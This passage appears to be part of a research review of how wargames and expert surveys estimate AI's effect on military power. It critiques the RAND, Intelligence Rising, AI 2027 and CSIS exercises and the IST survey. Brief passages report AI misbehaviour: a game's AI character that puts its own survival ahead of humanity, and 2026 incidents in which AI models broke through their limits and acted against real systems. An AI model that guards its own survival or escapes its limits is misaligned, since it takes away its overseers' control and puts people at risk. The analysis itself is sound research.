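Girven said in 2025 that RAND would combine results across scenarios, as did Smith and colleagues. The November 2026 report by Shenk, Girven and colleagues combines results from the Economic Crisis scenario and the Business and Civil Society scenario, but it leaves out the exercises most relevant to military power. RAND does not appear to have published a synthesis of all its scenarios by early December 2026.

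In both Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, players' advice on whether to confront China or work with it depended heavily on a judgement they had no good way to check. In Two Moonshots they had to judge whether AGI would bring a lasting lead, and in Robot Insurgency who had launched the attack. Investigators could eventually find out who launched the attack, but whether AGI brings a lasting lead may not be clear until some country has built it and its rivals have tried to catch up.

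## How scenarios and referees fix the speed of AI in a game

Game organisers can't wait to see whether a lead in AGI lasts, so somebody has to decide before or during play. In some games, the organisers state in the opening briefing what AI can do. In others, players advance AI by spending resources on a technology tree, the designers' chart of which discoveries make others possible. In many games, the control team rules on what a new capability achieves once a player uses it. With any of these methods, the speed of AI is mostly an input the designers chose, but readers of the final report can easily mistake it for the players' conclusion.

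### A crisis 18 months away

RAND's Day After AGI exercises set the speed of AI in the briefing given to players. Smith and colleagues set Robot Insurgency no more than 18 months ahead, in a world much like today's, because AI was improving so fast that they wanted to explore a near-term crisis. They also told players to assume that known vulnerabilities were about as bad as they are today.

This setting hides how long it takes to field new AI systems. The attack is already under way when players first meet, and the week between turns is too short for procurement or training to change anything. A player who thinks the Pentagon needs two years to put a new AI system into service faces the same choices as one who thinks it needs twelve, so the two could easily give the same advice.

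RAND's game doesn't let players see defenders adapt gradually. If AI improved over ten years, water and power companies would probably suffer smaller attacks first, and some would repair their systems after each one. In the game, the attacker's AI jumps ahead while the companies' defenses stay the same.

This setup is reasonable if AI jumps ahead within 18 months, since utilities replace little equipment in that time. But expecting such a jump is the sudden-shift view, and players who doubt it have to accept it to take part.

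### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising covers a much longer period. The game spans a decade, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped create it. It grew out of role-play sessions that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017, and it got its first full set of rules in 2019. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, by Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, describes it as a way to train AI developers and policy professionals and to explore possible futures.

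*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years, and in it a team chooses two policy actions and divides its AI research capacity among projects. The policy actions can be anything the players think of, from blockading Taiwan to opening a research laboratory in Africa. All the teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others are doing, and they can keep actions secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once and tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and soft power.

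The technology tree has two lanes and four levels. One lane covers language and models of how the world works. The other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. Research at the fourth level leads to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This can be either AGI, which in the game means a system that acts to achieve goals, or a broad collection of AI services.

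Players decide how hard to try to climb the tree, but the designers decide how many levels it has and what each one requires. A decade in the game is only five turns, so if the tree had twelve levels with the same requirements per level, few teams would get near the top, and the facilitators would not have seen the races to the finish that they describe. The facilitator can also introduce a breakthrough as an independent discovery, so teams that agree to slow down can't be sure that AI progress will slow.

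The designers say they made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts because they wanted players to conclude that progress might be quicker than the players had expected. Fast progress also kept the world's politics familiar for the whole game. By 2024 the faster pace had proved closer to reality than the designers' forecasts. This counts in favour of their tree, but it isn't evidence of what the players believed, because the players had no say in the pace.

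Once a team has a capability, dice rolls and the facilitator's rulings determine how the team can use it. When a team tries to steal a rival's research, the result depends on both sides' cyber power and a dice roll. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress. A team that finishes transformative AI rolls again to find out whether the system is safe. Facilitators varied somewhat in how they handled nationalisation and safety, so the same move could succeed in one session and fail in another.

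The 2024 paper draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling nearly 200 hours. Its main data are the recollections of the three facilitators who ran the games. They had filled in a form after only 17 of the games, recording the main events and how prominent themes such as espionage or military threats were. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each facilitator then separately listed answers to three questions, and Saeri led a session in which they grouped the answers.

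Several of their findings concern military power:

- More than one team often reached transformative AI on the final turn.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- Teams stole research through cyber operations in most games, and a large advantage in cyber power often decided the ending.
- Armed force seldom mattered much until late in the game. In about a third of the most recent games, though, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, which slowed AI progress without stopping it.

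The rules may have produced the first finding, which seems to count against a lasting first-mover advantage. Everyone near the top of the tree has a reason to finish on the last turn, which a real race doesn't have. The facilitators also found that governments reacted too slowly and that companies outran them in most games. But they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they had limited each government to two policy actions every two years, far fewer than the US government takes in reality.

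The choices that the rules left open are better evidence. The rules did not require the losing side to attack, and they allowed a team to hold back a finished system because it might be unsafe. Facilitators explicitly offered this second option in almost all games, but no team took it, even though many players were already worried about AI safety before the game.

The game barely represents how quickly militaries field new technology. Autonomous weapons and cyber weapons are on the technology tree, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no separate step in which a team must build factories or train troops before using them. Players who expected a long delay between invention and military use had no standard way to express that view, though they could have raised it when the facilitator was resolving an action.

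Players did frequently resist another idea, that one company could become rich enough to control everyone's future. The facilitators thought this resistance might reflect a realistic view of markets or a failure of imagination. This is a rare written record of players rejecting a game's premise, a problem survey organisers also face with respondents.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list serious limits. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper, and they regularly compared notes, so their impressions aren't independent. Players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America. At least 39 games included people with expertise in AI, but the groups that booked games were mainly companies, universities and think tanks, and the paper lists no category for armed forces. Start-ups appear only as outside shocks, although small companies made many of the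 real advances. The tree also goes out of date because, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), AI is changing faster than the game's makers can keep up with.

### A timetable from AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fixes the pace more tightly. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The group has run a tabletop exercise based on the scenario more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 people in each four-hour session. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

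*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by the AI researcher Steven Adler, describes an exercise that opens in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any person, and China has stolen a copy. AI then improves at the rate forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI. He rolled dice at the start to find out what his character valued, and learned that it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests.

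A more recent session, the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, moves the opening to January 2028. According to its notice, a facilitator called "Reality" rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. Turns last about 30 minutes and cover one to three months. A session of three to four hours therefore has six to eight turns and covers between six months and two years. Even in the longest version, a weapon that takes two years to field would enter service only as the game ended.

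Most sessions end with superintelligence, but this is little evidence of how likely superintelligence is, because the timetable leads there from the first turn. The differences between sessions are more interesting. Cyberattacks happen in every session, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a world war in a few, although the timetable is roughly the same.

The AI Futures Project starts its game in April 2027 because it considers this the last point in its scenario that is close to a robust prediction. It thinks major governments are unlikely to intervene before then but will consider extreme measures afterwards. This makes the date a sensible start for a game about governments, but it also means the whole game takes place in the part of the forecast that the project trusts least.

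More than a dozen early sessions of the exercise informed the *AI 2027* scenario, which now sets the speed of AI in later sessions. The exercise and the scenario therefore count as one source when they agree about how fast AI will move.

### One move under two assumptions

An invented example shows how a ruling can decide the result. In January 2030 an American company builds AGI. The US team uses the AGI to design undersea drones that could sink an invasion fleet, and tells China to end its blockade of Taiwan by the time the drones enter service. Each country needs two years to turn an AGI design into a working force. The control team has to decide whether China gives in, and its ruling depends on how far behind it thinks Chinese AI is.

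| | Six-month US lead | Five-year US lead |
|---|---|---|
| China reaches AGI | July 2030 | January 2035 |
| US drones enter service | January 2032 | January 2032 |
| Comparable Chinese drones enter service | July 2032 | January 2037 |
| US has such drones alone for | Six months | Five years |
| Likely ruling | China waits, and the demand fails | China gives in, or attacks before January 2032 |

The American players make the same move for the same reasons in both games. If the organisers then report that AGI broke the blockade, that finding comes from the control team's opinion of Chinese AI laboratories.

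Assumptions about fielding also matter. If China needs only one year to field its drones, it has a working force first despite a six-month American lead, but fielding them that quickly hardly matters against a five-year lead. A control team that never discusses fielding still makes an assumption about it, usually that both sides are equally quick.

### An experiment with 48 teams

Researchers can avoid depending on a single assumption by varying it across groups. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues did this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) with 48 teams made up of 214 people from government, the armed forces, intelligence and academia.

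The game was set in 2026. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and the crews were struggling to keep up. The ships had a new AI defense system that could choose targets and, if allowed, fire without human approval. The teams played deputy cabinet officials and advised the president on when to fire and how much to leave to the AI. In the second move, the president had used the system regardless of the team's advice, and it had killed people on the Chinese boats. The teams then planned a response.

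Each team received randomly chosen versions of three facts.

| What varied | One version | Other version | Effect on human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI in tests | 70–85 percent | 95–99 percent | None found |
| Crew training | Basic, with hands-on practice for some | Extensive, in realistic stress | None found |
| China's posture after the deaths | Moves to control the seas and air around Taiwan | Calls for calm and pulls its boats back | Yes |

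Surprisingly, accuracy made no detectable difference, even though the worse system could be wrong 30 percent of the time and the better one no more than 5 percent. Perhaps the experts cared more about China than about the system's accuracy. But a moderate effect could also have gone undetected, because an even split would have put only about 24 teams in each group. If 12 of 24 teams chose an option with the less accurate system, roughly 19 of 24 would have to choose it with the more accurate one before chance became an unlikely explanation.

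A team's own inclinations seemed to matter more. Teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again 94 percent of the time, while teams that had first tried to calm things down then acted aggressively 65 percent of the time. The measure is loose, because Lamparth and colleagues counted even gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive.

The experiment also fixed the pace of fielding. Players learned that the AI system had passed all its tests and was already deployed. Crew training was the factor that came closest to testing the pace of fielding, since a navy can own a system before its sailors know how to use it well. Nobody has published a comparable experiment that varies the length of a country's AI lead from team to team, though the same design would work for this.

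### AI as the opponent

Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models simulate teams of players. Depending on the model, the simulated teams chose between 9 and 16 of the 21 options about as often as the human teams did. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, and their choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. The newest model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so later models may do much better.

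Researchers are still trying to explain how AI players behave. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game with AI players in which two nuclear-armed countries had a border dispute. According to the rest of the paper's title, nobody knows where the escalation comes from.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a wargame with an AI player for members of Congress on 21 July 2026. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) gave the game's premise in advance, which was that China had obtained AI on the level of Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) also called the event a tabletop exercise, but it was a wargame in the strict sense.

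CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a wargame whose scenario begins in summer 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan. A bipartisan group played Washington, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), CSIS used only public information to train the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

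Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight railways, and five involved AI or data, such as software that plans deliveries. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. In the first move the Americans spread out their defenses, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. It later turned to delivery software that the Americans had left undefended, and tried to corrupt the information that officials would use to move troops and supplies.

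CSIS compares this with real Chinese operations, but the token rule would reward the same behaviour from any attacker. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defenders put two on each of ten targets. If the attacker needs five tokens to win a target, it can win four by ignoring the other six. If the designers decide that Mythos-level AI is worth ten extra tokens, the attacker can win six. CSIS's account doesn't explain whether or how better AI changed the number of tokens, so the game can't show how much military advantage such AI would bring.

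CSIS also concludes that the exercise showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. One game is weak evidence for this, especially since CSIS reports no comparison with human experts on China playing the same side. An agent that has learned from past operations may also copy what Chinese hackers did before they had Mythos-level AI, whereas in the game they already had it.

### Why designers fix the premise

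Designers have a good defence of these choices. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors in a problem matter, because players' decisions and discussions help to reveal them. Players therefore need something to decide. If they could dispute whether the AI in the briefing was possible, they might spend the whole two hours on that and never discuss whether to shut down the power grid. A fixed premise also makes sessions comparable, because if two groups hear the same briefing and give different advice, something other than the briefing must explain the difference.

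This justifies fixing the speed of AI within a session, but it doesn't require the same speed in every session. RAND's scenarios involve different levels of AI capability, but each also has a different crisis, so nobody can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the crisis.

The main obstacle to running one crisis at several speeds is the number of players it would need. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project proposes an online version of its exercise in which language models could play the other characters, so each game would need fewer people. The project hopes that millions of people will eventually try it. A few thousand would be enough to test a dozen speeds and see at which ones players start to attack each other.

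## Surveys of national security practitioners

Surveys can ask people how fast they expect AI to improve, whereas in most wargames the organisers decide the pace. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners more than 70 questions about AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 percent expected AI with human-level intelligence in every domain by 2032. But respondents mostly cited untrained staff, scattered data and slow procurement as the obstacles to military use of AI. Earlier surveys asked narrower questions, such as whether AI professionals would work on Pentagon projects and what makes officers trust military AI.

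### Who answered

When IST announced the project in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), it noted that little research existed on what people in national security think about advanced AI. IST borrowed an idea from Arthur Compton, a physicist who in 1942 had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. IST wanted to measure how likely people thought an AI catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept.

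IST wrote the questions between January and March 2026 with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, and two of that institute's researchers are among the report's four authors. IST collected answers from 30 April to 15 July. The survey took 30 to 50 minutes, and respondents who finished it could claim $150. All respondents received the questions on timelines, warfare and policy, and those with relevant expertise could also answer sections on cybersecurity (42 did), nuclear weapons (42), and chemical and biological weapons (25).

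A little under a third of IST's 350 invitations led to a completed survey. IST found people through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of those who answered, 87 percent had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired lieutenant generals.

The respondents were not typical of the people who run the armed forces. Only 35 percent named defense as an area of expertise, while 55 percent named technology or technology policy. Some 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs. The survey therefore mostly reflects the opinions of people in national security who already work on AI. Procurement officers who rarely think about AI were much less likely to be invited, though they help determine how quickly the armed forces get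 it.

### AGI by 2032

IST defined an "AGI-like" system as a future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. An "ASI-like" system would significantly surpass humans in all domains. Neither definition requires a system to act on its own, and IST notes that such systems might differ in autonomy. An AI that could only answer questions, and not run a supply depot, could in principle qualify as AGI-like.

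Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AGI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) treats the 50 percent year as the respondent's best guess. The median best guess was 2032, with 63 percent of respondents choosing 2032 or earlier and 80 percent choosing 2035 or earlier. The median 90 percent year was 2040, according to IST's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

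The median best guess for the transition from AGI to ASI was 2038, and the median gap between AGI and ASI was five years. The median dates are six years apart, presumably because IST calculated the gap for each person first. Twenty respondents thought the transition would never happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 81 percent expected it within ten years of AGI, but don't make clear whether this percentage includes those twenty. If it excludes them and everyone else gave a date, only about two thirds of all respondents expected ASI within ten years of AGI.

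An appendix on data cleaning shows that 17 people, about one respondent in seven, gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10 percent year that fell after their 50 percent year. This suggests that they had trouble with the format. IST dropped their 10 and 90 percent years but kept their best guesses, without asking them what they had meant. Keeping those guesses probably didn't distort the main result much. Even if all 17 had chosen 2032 or earlier, and IST had removed them, more than half of the remaining respondents would still have chosen 2032 or earlier.

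IST also combined the answers into a single curve of when AGI might arrive. This curve is less reliable than the medians because it depends on an assumed shape for each person's uncertainty. IST turned each respondent's three years into a lopsided bell curve. For someone who answered 2028, 2032 and 2050, that curve would have a standard deviation of about 3 years on the early side and 14 on the late side. IST then repeatedly picked a respondent at random and drew a year from that person's curve, discarding any year before 2026.

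Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. However, one of the two forecasts they cite is for "weakly general" AI, which is a lower standard than human-level intelligence in all domains.

Several respondents rejected the premise of these questions. One wrote that AGI and ASI were not useful ideas for making policy, and others suspected AI companies of defining the terms to attract investment. IST recorded these objections because it let respondents comment, whereas a game could easily miss them. IST did not publish how many respondents objected, or whether those who did still gave dates.

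### Loss of control and acceptable risk

IST asked respondents how likely AI was to be operating outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Answers clustered towards the two ends of that range, and few were near the median.

The wording may explain some of this spread. The press release describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the full report's description of the question doesn't include that condition. An AI agent that broke out of a test and operated uncontrolled for an afternoon would fit the report's description but not the press release's. In July and August 2026, after the survey had closed, companies and a government institute disclosed several incidents of this kind, in which AI models broke through their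 limits and acted against real systems.

Respondents thought mass deaths much less likely. Twenty-six percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority saw less than a 1 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Many therefore seem to have thought that AI could escape human control without killing millions of people.

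IST then asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group of respondents, 35 percent, chose less than 1 percent. But 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

The survey's best-known result comes from comparing these two answers. It covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions.

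| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 45 percent | 25 |
| In the same range as the limit | 16 percent | 9 |
| Below the limit | 39 percent | 22 |

The first two rows together make up the 61 percent that IST emphasised. Those 34 people are 31 percent of everyone who took the survey. The answers of the nine people in the middle row are also ambiguous, because respondents chose ranges rather than exact numbers. Someone who thought the risk was 2 percent and would accept 4 percent could choose the same range for both, even though the risk was below their limit. So fewer than half of the 56 clearly put the risk above what they would accept, but a chart heading in the report's appendix says that "most experts" did.

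### Numbers quoted at the launch

IST published the results on 2 September 2026 and held a webinar, which Mauro (2026) summarised in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. DiMolfetta (2026) covered the survey for the news site Nextgov in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*. Several of the numbers people quoted don't match the full report.

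| Where | Claim | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| IST's press release | 33 percent expected AI to be beyond human control within ten years | The median estimate of the chance was 33 percent |
| Webinar | Respondents were "very confident" that this would happen | Half put the chance at 33 percent or lower |
| IST's press release | 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above their limit | 34 of the 56 people who answered both questions did |
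| Webinar | 70 percent said AI already adds to the risk of biological weapons, and 33 percent said it will within two to three years | 33 percent said it already does, and 37 percent said it will within two to three years |
| IST's press release | 93 percent favored mandatory rules for AI in cybersecurity | 93 percent of the 42 people in the cybersecurity section favored some kind of standard |
| DiMolfetta | Nearly half of respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department | 47 percent of those with government service have, or about 41 percent of all respondents |

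The first claim presents a probability as a share of respondents. IST's web page for the survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, repeats the claim. The report doesn't give the share of people who thought loss of control more likely than not, but it must lie between a quarter and a half, because at least a quarter put the chance at 75 percent or more and half put it at 33 percent or less. The press release's number could therefore be roughly right by coincidence.

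Tkeshelashvili herself said that respondents were "very confident." She may have meant that they were confident there was a serious risk, which the 87 percent figure supports. She also described the 61 percent result as being about humans losing control of AI, but the question covered any catastrophe caused by AI. That would include a terrorist group using AI to design a virus, even if the AI did exactly what the group wanted.

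Most of these slips make the respondents sound more alarmed or more united than they were. News coverage can add to the problem. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 57 percent of respondents thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term, but didn't mention that only 42 people answered that part of the survey.

### Military uses and red lines

Asked where AI offered the armed forces the most opportunity, 73 percent of respondents chose cyber defense and 61 percent chose intelligence analysis. Only 2 percent saw no significant opportunity. Both leading choices depend mainly on software, so armed forces can adopt them without building the factories that Fearon's drone swarms would require.

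The highest-ranked danger was that AI would speed up military decisions until human commanders couldn't keep up. About 62 percent of respondents put this in their top three. Weapons that kill without human authorisation ranked second, and the erosion of America's technological lead by an adversary's AI ranked third. IST showed every respondent the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

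Fifty-four percent of respondents thought AI would make escalation between the United States and China more likely, and 7 percent thought it would make it less likely. Most expected AGI by 2032, but the group had no common view of how AI would change conflict overall. About a third were unsure, 23 percent expected new conflict between great powers, 19 percent expected more frequent regional wars, and 15 percent expected no significant change.

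Respondents also chose which uses of AI should be off limits.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| AI must not make decisions to use nuclear weapons | 96 percent |
| AI must not control nuclear command and communications by itself | 89 percent |
| AI must not start military actions that could escalate between states | 70 percent |
| AI must not carry out cyber operations by itself | 67 percent |
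| AI must not escalate a military operation by itself | 65 percent |
| AI must not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56 percent |
| AI must not carry out mass surveillance | 52 percent |

Respondents ranked weapons that use lethal force without human authorisation as the second greatest danger, but only 56 percent would ban such use of force. Perhaps some respondents had missile defense in mind, where a crew may have no time to approve each shot.

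Red lines can slow or prevent the military use of AI, however capable it becomes. If governments respected the nuclear red lines, people would still make every decision to use nuclear weapons even if AGI arrived in 2032. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions. For most other uses, the Pentagon is pushing for faster adoption, and wrote in its January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The respondents were more evenly divided on AI development: 38 percent wanted a balance between speed and safety, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed.

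One result in this part of the survey looks wrong. Respondents rated several diplomatic risks from one to five. More than a third gave the highest rating to the lack of international norms for military AI, but nobody gave that rating to any other risk. It would be surprising if over 100 people had answered this way. A fault in the form or in the coding could explain it, and the checks that IST describes did not cover rating questions.

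### Early AGI and slow adoption

Respondents answered open questions about what would help or hinder the US military in using AI. They wrote most often about people, saying that too few in government understand what AI can and can't do. Many thought data was the main technical problem, because the services keep it in separate systems that can't exchange it. In about a quarter of the answers on constraints, respondents blamed slow procurement, and in many they also criticised a culture that tolerates almost no failure.

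Someone can consistently expect both AGI by 2032 and slow military adoption, because how fast AI improves is a separate question from how fast militaries field it. Some respondents found slow adoption alarming because AI was improving so fast. They complained that national security officials assumed they had plenty of time, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

But the survey doesn't show when respondents expected AI to change military power, because the published results don't include an estimate of how many years the armed forces would need to put AGI to use. If AGI arrived in 2032, the two-year and twelve-year delays in the earlier examples would put its military effect in 2034 or 2044. The respondents' median dates for AGI and ASI were six years apart, so with any longer delay, ASI would exist before the armed forces had made full use of AGI.

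It is also unclear which AI the respondents had in mind. The questions about obstacles referred to "AI capabilities" in general, so many people probably described their trouble with the systems of 2026. One wrote that leaders overestimate what AI can do in the near term and underestimate how hard it is to build language models into military equipment. AGI might remove some of the obstacles, though it probably wouldn't affect them all equally.

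| Obstacle | What AGI could do about it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Too few skilled people | Do much of the technical work and train staff | Commanders would have to judge when to rely on it |
| Scattered data | Write software to connect the systems | Officials would have to grant access to secret data |
| Slow procurement and fear of failure | Prepare contracts and run tests faster | Someone would have to approve the money and take the blame |

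By this account, AGI would most directly relieve the shortage that respondents mentioned most. That favors the "rapid diffusion" position Sarma and colleagues describe, that capable AI would solve its own deployment problems. The remaining obstacles are mostly about authority. An institution can keep those in place as long as it likes, but war or a frightening Chinese advance might persuade it to remove them quickly.

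The two sets of answers may also come from different people. The open questions were optional, and IST hasn't published a comparison of what individuals wrote with the dates they gave. Perhaps the respondents who complained about procurement expected AGI much later than those who said little about it. IST could check this by comparing how often respondents who chose 2032 or earlier blamed procurement with how often those who chose a later year did. It has invited other researchers to propose analyses of the data and, according to Verma and Karlen (2026) in *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey Findings*, has brought experts together to examine the results.

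The leading military fear is that decisions will become too fast for human commanders. This could happen even if militaries adopt AI slowly, because a navy can take ten years to buy a system that then acts in seconds.

### Earlier surveys of AI professionals and officers

Concern about skilled people is older than the recent interest in AGI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Many commentators concluded that Silicon Valley would refuse to work for the military. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) tested this with a survey of AI professionals for CSET, the Georgetown research centre.

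The survey was emailed between March and May 2020 to about 4,000 people chosen at random from LinkedIn users with AI skills at American companies. Only 160 answered, or 4 percent. Of those who gave a view on working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent neutral and under a quarter negative. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones, and those who had already worked on Pentagon projects tended to be more positive.

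With such a low response rate, people who disliked the Pentagon may have ignored the email. Aiken and colleagues tried an invitation that didn't mention defense or national security, and it made no discernible difference to the response rate. This is reassuring but not conclusive, and they called their results only a first step. In *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, CSET compared the survey with another and found that most technology workers in both were willing to work on Pentagon projects.

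Once the armed forces have an AI system, officers still have to trust it enough to use it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied this trust among senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He defined trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. He ran a conjoint experiment, in which each person judges an example whose features vary at random. As the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* explains, he varied nine features of military AI, covering how forces would use it, what the results would be and who would oversee it. Because each officer read a randomly chosen version, he could attribute differences in trust to the features.

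Officers trusted AI more if it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose and left people some control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. International oversight also increased their trust. If officers won't rely on a system that nobody outside the military has checked, some regulation might get it into use sooner, even though people often expect regulation to slow adoption.

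Defense One (2026) reports that researchers also ran a survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to study automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is relying too much on a machine, and algorithm aversion is distrusting it too soon. One hypothesis was that the pressure of battle would make soldiers more likely to accept faulty advice from AI. If so, armed forces might come to rely on AI very quickly in a war without being ready to use it well.

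### Comparing the surveys

In a more recent survey, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal summarise the results in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. The experts were almost evenly split over who would be able to build the most advanced AI, with 46 percent expecting a few actors and 54 percent expecting dozens of states and other groups.

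| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Bearing on military power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues, 2020 | 160 US AI professionals | Willingness to work on Pentagon projects | Supply of skilled people |
| Lushenko, 2023 | Officers at two US war colleges | Features that affect trust in AI | Use of AI once the military has it |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | 111 US practitioners and experts | Dates, risks, obstacles and red lines | Capability pace and obstacles to fielding |
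| Brandt and Segal, 2026 | 350 foreign policy experts | Control and governance of AI in 2035 | Whether one country's lead could last |

These surveys can't show how opinion changed between 2020 and 2026, because the questions and respondents differed each time. Only the IST survey, of the four, published dates for AGI. A rise from one survey to the next in the share of people worried about autonomous weapons, for example, could be due entirely to the change in who answered.

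IST's respondents thought a shortage of technical talent was holding the military back. The CSET results suggest that in 2020 the shortage was not mainly because AI professionals refused to help, so pay, hiring rules or security clearances may have mattered more. AI professionals' willingness to help could have changed since. In early 2026, Anthropic's contract negotiations with the Pentagon broke down over the use of AI for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and nobody appears to have repeated the CSET survey after that.

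IST's respondents and Lushenko's officers both cared about human control. This agreement is somewhat persuasive because the studies used different methods. IST asked people directly what they would forbid, while Lushenko inferred what mattered to officers from their reactions to random changes in the survey. His results fit less well with the wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, in which the accuracy of an AI weapon had no detectable effect on the teams' advice. Officers may say in a survey that they trust precise systems more, yet give precision little weight in a crisis.

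Unlike IST's published results, the Council's survey covers whether a lead in AI would last. If dozens of states could build the most advanced AI by 2035, a country that reached AGI in 2032 would have little time to exploit its lead. The two surveys can't simply be combined to conclude that experts expect a lead of about three years, because different people gave the two answers, and those who expect AGI earliest may also be the ones who think a few companies or states will keep control of it.

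Tkeshelashvili has said IST's results can serve as a baseline. To measure change, IST would need to ask the same people the same questions again, ideally adding one on how many years the armed forces would take to put AGI to use.

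## Forecasting tournaments between experts and superforecasters

In a forecasting tournament, unlike in a survey such as IST's, the organisers wait for each question's deadline and then work out whose forecast came closest. The Forecasting Research Institute, which advised IST on its survey, held a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. In 2023 it ran a smaller project in which people with opposing views on AI looked for questions that might change their minds. Since June 2025 it has collected forecasts about AI from a standing panel. None of these projects is mainly about military power, but organisers could use the same methods to test forecasts of how fast AI will change it.

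### How the scoring works

Over *N* questions, a forecaster's average Brier score is

(1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast and *o* the outcome, either 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 1, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

If the organisers ask whether US forces will use an uncrewed fighter jet in combat by the end of 2028, an AI researcher might say 80 percent and a procurement officer 30 percent.

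| Forecaster | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, 80 percent | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Procurement officer, 30 percent | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The rule gives the researcher no reason to exaggerate. If she believes 80 percent and reports it, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. It would be 0.20 if she said either 100 percent to sound bold or 60 percent to sound cautious. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* but reports *q* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected score, so reporting *p* gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

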